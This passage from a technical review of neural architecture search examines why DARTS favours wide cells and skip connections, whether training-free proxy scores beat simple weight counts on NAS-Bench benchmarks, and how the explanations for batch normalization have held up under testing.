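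To test this, they kept each cell's operations and the order of its nodes but randomly chose new sources for the connections. The original DARTS cell learned faster and more steadily than its rewired variants, which learned more slowly the narrower and deeper they were. At ten times the original learning rate, one of the narrow variants did not train at all on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes). At a tenth of the original rate, the differences were small but the order was the same.

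They then kept the wiring and replaced the operations at random. The number of weights varied by about 30 per cent between these variants, but all learned at nearly the same speed as the original, so the speed comes mainly from the wiring.

### Two theorems about extreme cells

Stochastic gradient descent is known to converge faster and more steadily when the loss surface is smooth, meaning the gradient changes slowly as the weights move, and when the gradient varies little between random training examples. To explain why wide cells learn faster, Shu and colleagues plotted both properties around the trained weights and found smoother surfaces and less noise in the wide cells. They also tried to derive the difference mathematically.

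The derivation simplifies the cells a great deal. Each has a single input $x$, all its operations are linear, and the comparison covers only the two extremes. Node $i$ computes

$$y^{(i)} = W^{(i)}x \ \text{ in the widest cell}, \qquad \hat y^{(i)} = W^{(i)}W^{(i-1)}\cdots W^{(1)}x \ \text{ in the narrowest.}$$

In both cells the outputs of all $n$ nodes go into the same loss function. Let $\lambda^{(j)}$ be the largest eigenvalue of $W^{(j)}$, by which they mean the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose that in the widest cell the gradient for $W^{(i)}$ changes by at most $L^{(i)}$ per unit change in $W^{(i)}$, and that its variance is at most $(\sigma^{(i)})^2$. According to the two theorems, the corresponding limits for the narrowest cell are

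$$\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{(j)}\Big)L^{(i)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n\sum_{k=i}^{n}\Big(\frac{\sigma^{(k)}}{\lambda^{(i)}}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\lambda^{(j)}\Big)^2.$$

For four nodes whose matrices all have a largest eigenvalue of 2, with equal $L$ and $\sigma$ throughout, the upper bounds on the gradient's rate of change are $L$, $2L$, $4L$ and $8L$ for the four matrices, and those on its variance are $340\sigma^2$, $336\sigma^2$, $320\sigma^2$ and $256\sigma^2$. The result depends on eigenvalues above 1. If the largest eigenvalues were all one half, the bounds for the last matrix would be $L/8$ and $\sigma^2/16$, lower than in the widest cell.

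The proofs also contain an error. They assume that the loss has the same derivative with respect to each node in both cells, although the nodes hold different values. Suppose every node is a single number, every weight is 2, and the loss is half the sum of the nodes' squared errors. In the widest cell, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $W^{(4)}$ is $x^2$. In the narrowest, $\hat y^{(4)} = 8x\,W^{(4)}$, so the second derivative is $64x^2$, but the theorem's upper bound is $8x^2$. The smoothness theorem is therefore false as stated, and the variance theorem relies on the same assumption. In this example, though, the widest cell has an even greater advantage than the smoothness theorem implies.

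*Deep Architecture Connectivity Matters for Its Convergence* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later reached a similar conclusion without assuming linear operations. It analysed very wide ReLU networks and derived a quantity that limits how fast training is guaranteed to converge. It compared three small graphs with three layers each. For two uncorrelated inputs, the formulas give about 0.40 if the layers form a chain, 2.05 if they work side by side, and 2.69 for a mixed arrangement with shortcuts. Part of the increase comes from adding up more signals. Dividing by the number of paths gives 0.40, 0.68 and 0.67, so the chain is still lowest but the mixed graph is no longer highest.

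### Fast learning and final accuracy

This does not mean that wide cells are more accurate once fully trained. Shu and colleagues trained 13 rewired variants of each of four cells to convergence on CIFAR-10. Every cell except AmoebaNet's had some variants that were more accurate than the original. The most accurate variant of the ENAS cell seemed to be one with width 2c and depth 6, the greatest depth possible in that search space.

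They also changed all five popular architectures to make their cells as wide and shallow as the search space allows. The table gives the test error in per cent before and after the change. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Cell | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2.65 → 2.80 | 17.06 → 16.86 | 31.88 → 32.05 |
| AmoebaNet | 2.76 → 2.91 | 17.55 → 17.28 | 32.22 → 33.16 |
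| ENAS | 2.64 → 2.76 | 16.67 → 16.04 | 30.68 → 31.36 |
| DARTS | 2.67 → 2.73 | 16.41 → 16.15 | 30.58 → 31.33 |
| SNAS | 2.88 → 2.69 | 17.78 → 17.20 | 32.40 → 32.61 |

All five improved on CIFAR-100 and got worse on Tiny-ImageNet, and four of the five got worse on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 changes are about as large as those Yang and colleagues saw from changing the random seed. The test is also limited because the normal cells of NASNet, ENAS and SNAS already had the greatest width and smallest depth, so only their reduction cells could become wider or shallower.

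These results suggest that searches chose wide, shallow cells because short training rewards cells that learn fast. Greater width did not reliably improve accuracy, so an accuracy advantage does not explain the choice. Shu and colleagues did not run the most direct test of the short-training explanation, which would be to repeat a search with longer training and see whether the preference for wide cells disappears.

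### Cells full of skip connections

DARTS also had a more damaging preference for skip connections, which often filled its cells. In this literature, a skip connection is the identity operation, which has no weights. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, showed how bad this could get by running DARTS in four smaller search spaces, S1 to S4. S1 offers two operations per connection, and the pair is chosen separately for each. S2 offers a separable convolution and a skip connection everywhere, and S3 adds the zero operation. In S4 the only alternative to the convolution is random noise, which a search should never choose.

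DARTS filled most of the cells from S1 to S3 with skip connections, and in S4 it chose noise for five of the eight operations. Meanwhile the mixture's validation error kept falling, so the search appeared to be going well.

Zela and colleagues proposed that sharp curvature was responsible. If the validation loss rises steeply when the mixture numbers α change, turning the mixture into an ordinary cell should do more harm than if the loss rises gently. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to α. Across 24 architectures from S1, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the final cell's test error.

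They used this finding to decide when to stop a search early. The search ends when the eigenvalue, averaged over a few passes through the data, has grown by more than a third in five passes, and the program returns the cell from before the increase. They tested the rule in the four spaces on three sets of images, and the average error fell in all twelve cases. In S1 on CIFAR-10 it fell from 4.66 to 3.05 per cent. They also developed R-DARTS, which runs four searches with different amounts of regularization on the network's weights and keeps the best cell. In the full DARTS space, R-DARTS did no better than DARTS on CIFAR-10 (2.95 against 2.91 per cent error) but reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.6 to 18.0 per cent.

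The rule's success does not prove that curvature causes the failure, because any rule that stops the search before skip connections take over might help. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a much simpler rule in *DARTS+*. As *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) describes it, the search ends once the normal cell contains two or more skip connections.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, later found good cells in searches where the eigenvalue kept growing. In one S3 comparison, plain DARTS ended with an eigenvalue of 0.52 and a cell with 94.84 per cent accuracy, while their method ended with 0.42 and 97.58 per cent. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) describes another variant, which avoided excess skip connections while its eigenvalues stayed low. High curvature is therefore a useful warning sign in plain DARTS, but it does not always lead to a bad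 cell.

### Skip connections speed up training

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, offered an explanation much like the one for wide cells. They considered a cell whose connections mix a convolution, a skip connection and the zero operation. For a wide enough network with the mixture held fixed, they proved that each step of gradient descent multiplies the training loss by at most $1 - \eta r/4$, where η is the learning rate and

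$$r \propto \sum_{s=0}^{h-2}\Big(a_{\text{conv}}^{(s,\,h-1)}\Big)^2\prod_{t=0}^{s-1}\Big(a_{\text{skip}}^{(t,\,s)}\Big)^2.$$

The cell has $h$ nodes numbered from 0, and $a^{(t,s)}$ is an operation's share of the mixture on the connection from node $t$ to node $s$. The formula includes convolution shares only for connections into the last node, and it multiplies the shares of skip connections together. In the term for $s = 3$, doubling the convolution's share quadruples the term, while doubling all three skip shares multiplies it by 64. Larger skip shares therefore improve the guaranteed speed, so gradient descent on α should favour them.

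That last step requires the validation loss to fall along with the training loss. Zhou and colleagues justify this on the grounds that both sets of images come from the same distribution, but that argument becomes less convincing as the network starts to fit its training images. In an experiment, they built cells from convolutions and replaced 0, 37.5 or 62.5 per cent of the convolutions with skip connections. The more they replaced, the faster the network converged. They also proved that a shallow cell has a faster guaranteed rate of convergence than a deep one, so the same theory covers the preference that Shu and colleagues had found.

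Their remedy, PR-DARTS, gives every operation its own on–off gate so that operations no longer compete for shares, penalizes skip connections more than other operations, and rewards long paths through the cell. The cell it found had an error of 2.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 24.1 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 2.76 and 26.7 for the published DARTS cell. These results support the theory only weakly, because penalizing skip connections should reduce their number whatever the reason for their dominance. P-DARTS, with its simple limit on skip connections, had already reached errors of 2.50 and 24.4 per cent.

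Chu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding a separate shortcut beside every connection. If DARTS favours skip connections because they help the mixture train, it should stop favouring them once the added shortcuts provide that help. The shortcuts' strength, β, was gradually reduced to zero during the search so that the final cell did not contain them. In S3, the average error fell from 4.58 per cent with no extra shortcut to 3.11 with an initial β of 0.1, 3.04 with 0.4, 2.76 with 0.7 and 2.65 with 1, as the explanation predicts. Results on depth also fit the explanation. Deep networks need shortcuts more than shallow ones do, and *DARTS without a Validation Set* reports that DARTS chose even more skip connections when the search network was deeper, up to 16 out of 16 operations.

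### Why the largest share misleads

In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argued that it is reasonable for the share of skip connections to grow during the search, and that the fault lies in how DARTS selects the final architecture afterward. The earlier explanations treat the growth itself as a fault in the search.

Wang and colleagues started from the observation that successive layers in a network with shortcuts all seem to refine an estimate of the same signal, so swapping two layers doesn't ruin the network. Swapping layers reduced the accuracy of a ResNet from 94 to 83 per cent and that of VGG, which has no shortcuts, from 93 to 10 per cent. When they swapped connections in a trained DARTS mixture, accuracy fell only from 88 to 81 per cent, so the mixture behaves more like a ResNet than like VGG.

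Suppose that a connection receives $x$, its convolution outputs $o(x)$, and both estimate an ideal signal $m^*$. If their errors are uncorrelated, the mixture with the smallest error variance gives the skip connection the share

$$a_{\text{skip}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(o(x)-m^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(o(x)-m^*)+\mathrm{Var}(x-m^*)}.$$

If the convolution's error variance is three times that of $x$, the skip connection should get 75 per cent of the weight. The incoming signal $x$ is already the output of an earlier mixture, so it tends to be closer to $m^*$ than a single convolution's output. As the network trains, $x$ gets closer still, and the skip connection's share should rise. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the two shares did grow with the mixture's accuracy.

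However, $x$ is a good estimate only because convolutions elsewhere in the network have improved it. If DARTS keeps the skip connection everywhere, it removes the convolutions that made $x$ a good estimate. In S2, the skip connection had the larger share on 12 of 14 connections. Yet on half of the connections, the network did better when Wang and colleagues kept the convolution and retrained the rest.

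They therefore trained the mixture as before but replaced the final selection step. Their method removes each operation on a connection in turn and keeps the one whose removal lowers accuracy most. It then trains the network briefly before moving to the next connection. Cells chosen this way in the full DARTS space had an average error of 2.61 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.00 per cent for cells chosen by keeping the operations with the largest shares. When they kept the brief training but selected by largest share, the error was 2.85 per cent, so the training alone accounts for less than half of the gain.

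The table compares the fixes by CIFAR-10 test error in per cent. The method for choosing the reported cell varies between papers, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points mean little.

| Method | Explanation behind it | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | | 3.84 | 4.85 | 3.34 | 7.20 |
| Stop when curvature rises | sharp curvature | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| R-DARTS | sharp curvature | 2.78 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 3.56 |
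| Extra shortcut during the search | skips speed up training | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.42 | 2.86 |
| Select by removing operations | largest share misleads | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.49 | 2.64 |
| The same, with all shares kept equal | largest share misleads | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.52 | 2.58 |

All the fixes worked, so their success alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The selection experiment is the most informative because it starts from the same kind of trained mixture as DARTS and still gets much better cells, so the mixture must have contained enough information to choose well. The last row suggests that learning the shares by gradient descent, the central idea of DARTS, was unnecessary in these spaces.

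Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues can both be right. Skip connections may gain a large share because they help the mixture train, and that share may still be a poor guide to the best cell. Neither mathematical argument explains the noise in S4, where the search had no skip connections to choose. In 2025, *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* extended the variance argument to a mixture that includes pooling.

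### The few parts that matter

By 2022, researchers had trained enough cells to study which of their features affect accuracy. Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, used more than 50,000 architectures from the DARTS space, found by random sampling and over ten search methods. They took the best 5 per cent and estimated how much each operation affected accuracy by changing its type or moving one end of its connection. Training every altered network would have taken too long, so they used a model to predict accuracy, then checked the main findings by training networks.

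Most operations had little effect on accuracy. In 30 of the good architectures, Wan and colleagues disabled operations one after another, starting with the least important. On average, accuracy fell significantly only after they had disabled six of the 16. Disabling almost half of the operations in this order did about as much harm as disabling the two most important ones. The separate search for a reduction cell was also largely unnecessary, since replacing that cell with a copy of the normal cell made no significant difference.

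Of the seven available operations, only the skip connection and the two sizes of separable convolution were often important in normal cells, and all three were familiar. Skip connections helped when they formed a residual link, which carries a cell's input around an operation and adds it to the result, as in a ResNet. Such links appeared in 98.5 per cent of the best architectures but would appear in only about half of random ones. Elsewhere in the cell, skip connections helped little or did harm. Wan and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to position makes them hard for a search to place.

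They turned these findings into two rules for drawing random cells. Skip connections must run from both inputs to the first intermediate node of the normal cell, and every other operation must be a separable convolution. The worst of 100 cells drawn under these rules had a lower predicted error than about 95 per cent of the architectures in the collection.

Wan and colleagues then trained two of these random cells at full size. On CIFAR-10, the random cells had errors of 2.27 and 2.29 per cent, while nine published cells retrained in the same way ranged from 2.27 to 2.92. On ImageNet, the random cells had errors of 24.4 and 23.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 to 27.3 for published results. Wan and colleagues also edited the nine published cells to obey the rules. Six improved, by up to 0.44 points, and the other three got worse by at most 0.04.

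This is an advantage explanation, and its predictions held for cells that were mostly found by methods outside the original collection. The advantage is over other cells in the same search space, and it comes from features that were already standard in hand-designed networks. In an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, plain convolutions did almost as well as separable ones, so separable convolutions may only be the best of the operations on the DARTS list. The random cells that obeyed both rules varied considerably in width and depth but little in accuracy.

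## Using theory to rank cells without training (2020–2023)

Wan and colleagues found their two rules by studying tens of thousands of cells whose accuracy they already knew or could predict. A good theory should rank cells without such data, including cells its author never examined, as long as the property it says makes a cell good can be computed before training. This tests the theory directly, because the ranking could easily be wrong. From 2020, several groups ran this test, mostly to speed up searches, since scoring an untrained cell takes seconds.

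### A table of 15,625 trained cells

The test requires many cells trained in the same way. Dong and Yang published such a collection, NAS-Bench-201, in 2020. Each cell has four nodes and six connections, one between every pair of nodes. Each connection holds one of five operations: zero, a skip connection, a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3 convolution or average pooling. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, of which 6,466 are distinct. The benchmark lists each cell's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes.

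Another benchmark, NAS-Bench-101, contains the 423,624 cells on which Yu and colleagues tested weight sharing. NAS-Bench-301 covers the DARTS space, which has far too many networks to train them all, so a model fitted to about 60,000 trained networks predicts the accuracy of the rest.

Researchers judge a score by its rank correlation with accuracy. Suppose five cells, from most to least accurate, are A, B, C, D and E, and a score ranks them A, C, B, E, D. The score orders eight of the ten pairs correctly and two incorrectly, so Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, is 0.8 here, so the two measures are not interchangeable. The order C, A, B, D, E also has a tau of 0.6, but a search that picked the top-scoring cell would choose the third most accurate one.

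### Overlapping activation patterns

Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, started from the fact that each ReLU in a network is either on or off for a given image. The states of all $N$ ReLUs form a binary code. If two images have the same code, the network applies the same linear map to both, and Mellor and colleagues reasoned that training would then have trouble separating them. They took a batch of images and filled a matrix $K$ with the number of ReLUs in the same state for each pair:

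$$K_{ij} = N - d(c_i, c_j), \qquad \text{score} = \log |K|,$$

where $d$ counts the differences between two codes and $|K|$ is the determinant. For two images whose codes differ in $h$ places, $|K| = h(2N - h)$. With ten ReLUs, that is 0 if the codes are identical, 19 if they differ in one place and 100 if they differ everywhere.

The score correlated positively with accuracy in every search space the researchers tried. Tau was between 0.55 and 0.61 on NAS-Bench-201, 0.47 on networks with DARTS cells, 0.29 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.22 on networks with cells from the AmoebaNet space. Replacing the photographs with random noise hardly changed the pattern, so the score reflects the architecture more than the images.

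Part of what it reflects is size. Dividing every entry of $K$ by $N$ gives a matrix $M$ of shares, and for $m$ images

$$\log |K| = m \log N + \log |M|.$$

The argument about separating images applies only to $M$, but the score also depends on the number of ReLUs. For a batch of 128 images, doubling that number while keeping the shares unchanged adds $128 \log 2 \approx 89$ to the score. Scores on NAS-Bench-201 ranged from roughly 1,300 to 1,700.

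The accuracies in NAS-Bench-201 were also public before the researchers settled on this score. The first version of their paper used a different score, based on how the network's output responds to small changes in each image. If researchers use a benchmark to help choose a score, the two agree partly because the score was chosen to fit, so results from other search spaces are better evidence.

### The neural tangent kernel

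A training step on one image also changes the network's output for other images, and the neural tangent kernel measures by how much. For a network with a single output $f$ and weights $\theta_k$, it is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_k}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

With a squared-error loss, a small step of gradient descent on image $x'$ with target $y'$ changes $f(x)$ by about $-\eta\,\Theta(x, x')\,(f(x') - y')$.

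In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training, so one can calculate how training will go. The values of $\Theta$ for all pairs of training images form a matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The error splits into separate parts, and after $t$ steps part $i$ has shrunk by a factor of $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$. Since the largest usable learning rate is about $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the slowest part shrinks as

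$$e^{-2t/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}.$$

The ratio κ is the condition number. For two images with $\Theta(x,x) = \Theta(x',x') = 1$ and $\Theta(x,x') = c$, the eigenvalues are $1 + c$ and $1 - c$. Raising $c$ from 0.5 to 0.99 raises κ from 3 to 199, and the slowest part of the error then takes about 69 steps to halve instead of about one. This slow part is the difference between the two images' errors, so a network that responds to both images in nearly the same way is slow to learn to tell them apart, much as in the theory of signal propagation.

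Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, used κ to measure how easily a cell trains. They paired it with the number of linear regions, which counts the different on–off patterns a network's ReLUs can form across all inputs. A network with more regions can represent more complicated functions. On NAS-Bench-201, κ had a tau of −0.42 with accuracy, so cells with a lower κ tended to be more accurate. The number of regions had a tau of 0.5. The best cells by either measure contained many 3 × 3 convolutions. Those with a low κ also had many skip connections, while those with many regions had 1 × 1 convolutions instead.

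TE-NAS adds the two rankings together. It starts with every operation present on every connection and repeatedly removes the least important ones. On NAS-Bench-201 it took 26 minutes on one GPU and found cells with an average accuracy of 93.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The best cell in the benchmark has 94.4 per cent and a standard ResNet has 94.0, so TE-NAS did not improve on the familiar design. In the DARTS search space, its cells had an average error of 2.63 per cent after a search of 0.05 GPU-days.

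κ was already questionable as a measure of quality because it describes how fast a network learns, and the wide cells that learned fastest were not reliably more accurate.

### Scores borrowed from pruning

*Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) took most of its scores from pruning, which deletes weights from a network while doing as little harm as possible. One of them, snip, uses $|\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta|$ to estimate how much the loss would change without a given weight. Another, synflow, uses no images. It makes all weights positive, removes the activation functions and normalization, feeds in an input of ones and adds up the outputs to get $R$. The importance of a weight is $\theta\,\partial R/\partial\theta$. Each method adds these values over all weights to get the network's score.

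On NAS-Bench-201, synflow's Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.74 to 0.76, and snip's was 0.58 to 0.63. A carefully designed proxy task with shortened training reached only 0.61 on CIFAR-10, although its inventors had reported 0.87 on a sample of 50 networks. But synflow is not based on a theory of accuracy. Its inventors designed it to stop pruning from deleting whole layers, and Abdelfattah and colleagues declined to explain why any of the scores work.

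Ning, Tang and colleagues showed mathematically that synflow rises with the number of layers (*Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, 2020). In a plain chain of $n$ layers, $R$ is proportional to the weights of each layer, so each layer contributes $R$ and the score is $nR$. With typical starting weights, adding a layer of width $w$ multiplies the expected value of $R$ by $\sqrt{6w}/2$, or about 4.9 for a width of 16.

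They also found a pair of cells that snip ranks in the wrong order. A chain of three 3 × 3 convolutions has an accuracy of 88.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and adding a skip connection from the first node to the last raises it to 94.0 per cent. The same change lowers the snip score from 3,063 to 37. Without the skip connection, gradients grow enormously as they pass back through the network. Snip uses large gradients as a sign of importance, so it gives the higher score to the cell with this training problem.

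### Counting weights instead

Ning and colleagues compared the scores with simple counts that involve no theory. The table gives Kendall's tau between each measure and accuracy on CIFAR-10. The NAS-Bench-101 column covers only part of that benchmark.

| Score | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of activation patterns | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mellor and colleagues' first score | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
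| synflow | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| snip | −0.21 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Number of calculations per image | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Number of ReLU layers | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Only the overlap score does as well as the number of weights in all three spaces, and it is never better by more than 0.03. Counting ReLU layers does about as well on two of the benchmarks. The overlap score and the ReLU count rank cells very similarly, with a tau of 0.88 between them on both NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-301, as one would expect from the $m \log N$ term.

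The overlap score is worse at finding the best cells. On NAS-Bench-201, 16 per cent of the cells it placed in the top 5 per cent belonged there, compared with 28 per cent for the number of weights and 33 per cent for synflow. Ning and colleagues traced the problem to the overlap score's tendency to rank cells with 1 × 1 convolutions above those with 3 × 3 convolutions.

Neither TE-NAS measure beats these counts on NAS-Bench-201, where the number of weights has a tau of 0.51 to 0.61 depending on the images. *GreenMachine* (2024) reports that, for CIFAR-10 cells, the correlation with accuracy was 0.33 for TE-NAS's score and 0.52 for the number of weights. In a second space, where the cell stays the same and only the number of channels varies, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.86. The overlap score reached 0.60 for cells but only 0.54 for channel numbers. Synflow did best in the second space,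 with 0.93, but it grows with the size of the network, which is an advantage when only size varies.

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the widest comparison, testing 13 scores, including simple counts, on 28 combinations of search space and task. The overlap score and the number of calculations did best overall. Scores such as snip did well on NAS-Bench-201 but usually did worse than the counts elsewhere. Most scores also ranked cells with many skip connections lower, although their number had almost no correlation with accuracy.

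Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to correct such biases by dividing a score by the unwanted quantity plus a constant. For synflow on CIFAR-100, the constant that worked best reduced the correlation with cell size from 0.57 to 0.35 and raised the correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. Removing the bias completely lowered the correlation with accuracy to 0.64, because larger cells are somewhat better in that space.

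### The same cells on other tasks

*A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022), on the ICLR Blog Track, describes a different test, which keeps the cells and changes the task. The researchers trained 1,000 NAS-Bench-201 cells on two new sets of images. One consists of CIFAR-100 photographs projected onto a hemisphere and rotated at random. The other consists of random noise images labeled by randomly initialized networks. The table shows Spearman correlations with accuracy.

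| Score | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 on a hemisphere | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| synflow | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Mellor and colleagues' first score | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| snip | 0.68 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| Number of weights | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Since synflow and the number of weights ignore the images, they rank the cells identically for every task. The best cells differed between tasks, so neither score could succeed on all of them. On the artificial images, choosing a cell by snip would have been worse than choosing at random. The researchers did not test the overlap score or κ in this way. Across these and nine other tasks, the number of calculations had the best average rank of the eight scores they compared.

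In the same study, Mellor and colleagues' first score had a correlation of 0.69 with CIFAR-10 accuracy when computed before training and −0.02 when computed after one pass through the data. If the score measured a lasting property of a good cell, one would expect the correlation to rise as the network trained. The overlap score still correlates with accuracy after training, according to Ning and colleagues, but so does the number of ReLUs.

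As late as 2026, *CoRA-NAS* reported that no single score reliably beats counts of weights or calculations both when networks vary in wiring and when they vary in size. That includes ZiCo, a gradient-based score whose inventors had reported that it consistently beat the number of weights. ZiCo did well on NAS-Bench-201 but lost to the number of weights in a search space where networks varied in size.

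### Useful scores and evidence for a theory

Many researchers would say that a score can be useful without explaining anything. White and colleagues describe the scores as "weak learners" that improve other methods when combined with them. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a model on 100 cells to predict accuracy from a cell's wiring, and its predictions for other cells had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with their actual accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they added all 13 scores as inputs, and it was just as high with the scores alone. *ZAPS* (2026) also feeds the scores into a learned predictor.

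This reply is right about search, but it offers little support for the theories behind the scores. A predictor learns from trained cells how much weight to give each score, and can even reverse a score that falls as accuracy rises. Its success shows that the scores contain information about accuracy, but not that their inventors were right about why.

To support its theory, a score has to predict something that simple counts do not. One way to check is the partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that runs through the number of weights:

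$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{sa} - r_{sw}\,r_{aw}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sw}^2)(1 - r_{aw}^2)}},$$

where $s$ is the score, $a$ the accuracy and $w$ the number of weights. For the overlap score on NAS-Bench-301, Krishnakumar and colleagues' figures are $r_{sa} = 0.49$, $r_{sw} = 0.95$ and $r_{aw} = 0.47$. The result is about 0.16, so most of the score's apparent success there could come from favouring larger networks.

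A stricter test would compare cells with the same number of weights, calculations and ReLU layers, in a search space not used to choose the score. Ning and colleagues' pair of cells comes close. A skip connection has no weights, so counting weights gives both cells the same score, although their accuracies differ by 5.5 points. Cells with a low κ on NAS-Bench-201 tended to have many skip connections, so κ might well rank this pair correctly, but Ning and colleagues did not test κ.

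## Normalization layers designed by people and by search (2015–2021)

Most explanations of Swish and of the searched cells did badly when tested. Search is not to blame if explanations of hand-designed components do just as badly. Batch normalization is a good comparison because its designers stated their reason for it in advance and several groups later tested that reason.

### Internal covariate shift

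A network usually trains on small batches of examples. Batch normalization takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that one unit produces for the $m$ examples in a batch, computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and outputs

$$y_i = \gamma\,\hat x_i + \beta, \qquad \hat x_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The values 1, 3, 5 and 7, for example, have mean 4 and variance 5, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and can use them to restore the original values if those work better.

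Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) designed batch normalization to reduce internal covariate shift by fixing the mean and variance of layer inputs. They reasoned that later layers have to readjust whenever an update to earlier layers shifts their inputs. With batch normalization, an ImageNet network reached the same accuracy as it had without it in a fourteenth of the training steps.

This explanation came before the results and led to a prediction that could have failed. But the layer also changes the size of the gradients and adds noise from the choice of batch, so its success did not show which effect was responsible.

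Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by reintroducing the supposed problem, unstable distributions. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after every normalization layer. The mean and variance of the noise changed at each step, which made the distributions less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and much better than the one without normalization.

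The next normalization layer removes some of the added shift, which may be why the same noise stopped an unnormalized network from training. Even so, the distribution of every layer's inputs changed abruptly at each step in the normalized network, and this hardly slowed its training.

Santurkar and colleagues also defined covariate shift more broadly, as the change in a layer's gradient when earlier layers are updated. Batch normalization often increased this shift. The original explanation therefore failed, even though it had led to a useful layer.

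### A smoother loss

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" argues that batch normalization helps by making the loss surface smoother, so the optimizer can safely take larger steps, rather than by reducing internal covariate shift. In the paper's measurements on the VGG network, the gradient changed far less over a step in its own direction with normalization than without it.

They also proved a bound for a single layer. Let $g$ hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs across the batch, and let $\hat g$ hold the same derivatives after a normalization layer is inserted. If the later layers pass back the same gradient in both cases, then

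$$\|\hat g\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\Big(\|g\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, g\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \hat x, g\rangle^2\Big).$$

The subtracted terms arise because normalization undoes the effect of adding the same number to all the outputs in a batch or multiplying them all by the same positive factor. These changes no longer affect the loss, so the gradient loses its components in those directions. For the batch above, with $g = (1, 2, 3, 2)$ and $\gamma = \sigma$, the squared length of the gradient falls from 18 to 1.2.

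Santurkar and colleagues found that three other ways of normalizing worked about as well as batch normalization, even though they caused more distributional shift than no normalization. This favours smoothness over covariate shift as the explanation for why batch normalization helps. But their experiments left out residual networks, where batch normalization mattered most and where shortcuts have similar benefits.

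Later measurements did not always find the smoothing. In *PyHessian* (2019), Yao, Gholami and colleagues computed the curvature of the loss directly and found that batch normalization does not necessarily reduce it, especially in shallower networks. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) examined training that uses the full dataset at every step. On a parabola with curvature $s$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1 - \eta s$ at each step and diverges once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In the experiment, curvature along the path started near zero, jumped to $2/\eta$ and stayed there. This happened with or without batch normalization, so the learning rate determined the curvature at that stage.

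*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggested another explanation, that the layer helps by letting the network learn the length and direction of its weight vectors separately.

### The shrinking residual branch

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, raised another objection to the smoothness explanation. With small batches, the best learning rate was about the same with and without normalization, and far below the largest stable rate. The normalized networks were still more accurate, so allowing larger learning rates could not be the main benefit of normalization.

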